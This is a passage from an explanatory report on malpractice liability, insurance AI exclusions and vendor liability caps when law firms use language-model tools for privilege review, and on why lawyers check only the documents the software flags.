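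The argument could also arise in a small case. If a language model costs five cents a document, checking 10,000 outgoing documents costs $500. Suppose a lawyer reads them all, misses Adler's memo and never runs the check. The client's expert could run an ordinary tool on the memo and show the jury that the tool flags it at once. This evidence would be powerful but somewhat unfair, because a tool that flags half the collection would probably flag the memo too. The expert should have to show how many other documents the tool would have flagged for the lawyer to reread.

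For now, a lawyer is probably at greater risk of a malpractice claim for not seeking a Rule 502(d) order than for not using AI. Logikcull reports that several federal judges, including Andrew Peck, have called failing to get one malpractice. Thomas and colleagues warned in 2009 that a court might consider that failure unreasonable in itself.

### What insurers have done

Malpractice insurance usually pays to defend a lawyer against a claim like J-M's and covers the loss if she is liable. It typically doesn't pay court sanctions, fines or disciplinary penalties (The Daily Record, *AI hasn't triggered flood of legal malpractice claims, but insurers watching*, 2026).

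Most insurers have not excluded AI from these policies. IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* quotes Sean Burke, a broker, who says that the vast majority of law firm policies have no express AI exclusion and that the question about AI at renewal is still largely a "check-the-box inquiry". But some insurers have gone further, according to Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* and The Daily Record:

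| Insurer | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hamilton | Has put broad AI exclusions in professional liability policies since 2024 |
| Berkley | Has written a broad exclusion for the actual or alleged use of AI |
| Berkley Select | Has no AI exclusion in place and asks law firms no extra questions about AI |
| ALPS | Expects to ask firms more detailed questions about how they use AI |

An insurer may have an exclusion available without applying it to lawyers, which could explain why Berkley Select, part of the Berkley group, has none. By November, however, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies. The National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* reports that the standard generative AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026 were written for general liability insurance,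 which covers things like injury and property damage. A malpractice policy therefore needs to be checked separately for AI exclusions.

Insurers and brokers give different accounts of how common AI-related malpractice claims are. In a May 2026 survey by the broker EPIC, seven of 13 malpractice insurers said that such claims had increased over the past year. The 13 insure more than 80% of the 200 largest US law firms. In August, an insurer and a broker told The Daily Record that they had seen few or no claims directly about AI. These accounts can both be right, because claims could have risen and still be rare. Much of the concern is about court filings with invented citations, and EPIC doesn't say whether any claim involved privilege review.

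An AI exclusion could leave a firm uninsured even if lawyers confirm every flag. Berkley's wording excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI. If software failed to flag Adler's memo and the company then produced it, a claim over the disclosure would seem to arise out of the use of AI.

Coverage can also be disputed under a policy without an exclusion. Burke expects coverage to apply where firms have "human oversight, review and protocols". A firm that uses flag-and-confirm would probably say it does, but an insurer could reply that nobody reviewed the document that leaked. If an insurer asks on an application form whether lawyers review all AI output, the firm should explain that they read the flagged documents and a sample of the rest. A simple "yes" could give the insurer grounds to contest a claim.

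### What the vendor will pay

A firm that bears the cost of a leak may want to recover the money from the company whose software missed the document, but it will often have signed away most of that right. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, written for the UK market, says that most AI suppliers significantly limit their liability. If a contract capped damages at a year's fees of $100,000, for example, a firm that lost $1.5 million would have to find the other $1.4 million elsewhere.

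The cap can also affect the firm's own insurance. An insurer that pays a claim usually wants to recover what it can from anyone else at fault, and Browne Jacobson notes that UK policies commonly exclude claims where the insured has limited those rights by contract. A firm that accepts the vendor's standard terms could therefore lose its insurance cover as well as any recovery from the vendor above the cap. It should show those terms to its insurer before signing and get any exception to the exclusion in writing.

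Insurance Insider US reports that negligence suits over generative AI output don't name the legal AI vendors, because the vendors' contracts shift liability to the firm using the tool. The firm accepts the risk by reviewing the output before anyone else sees it. That arrangement makes more sense for a draft brief, which a lawyer can read in full, than for a privilege screen, where the most dangerous output is the label "Not Privileged" on millions of documents that nobody will read. A firm with bargaining power could ask the vendor to accept a higher liability cap for technical failures, such as documents the tool never processed, which even a careful lawyer may not be able to detect.

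### Whether liability explains the practice

Lawyers check the documents that software flags as privileged and not the others. They usually defend this human confirmation by saying that software makes mistakes, which is true but doesn't explain why they check only the flagged documents. If accuracy were the main reason, they would put more effort into the unflagged documents, where a mistake is harder to undo.

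Fear of liability explains more of why lawyers keep people in privilege review. A lawyer who follows common practice is easier to defend than one who uses an unusual method, even if it misses fewer privileged documents. Insurers and vendors also expect a person to review the software's work, and a lawyer must sign for every document she withholds. She can do all of this without knowing how many privileged documents the review missed.

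But liability doesn't fully explain the practice either. J-M sued over documents that went out, so a lawyer who worried mainly about malpractice would concentrate on the unflagged set. Cost seems to explain the rest. In 2009, Thomas and colleagues described reading only the keyword hits as a common way to limit manual review. Lawyers were therefore using flag-and-confirm to avoid reading everything long before they used language models for review.

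If liability and cost matter more than accuracy, better software alone may not change the practice much. A court ruling that a firm acted reasonably in relying on a tested tool, or an insurer's written promise to cover such reliance, could persuade more lawyers than a few extra percentage points of recall.
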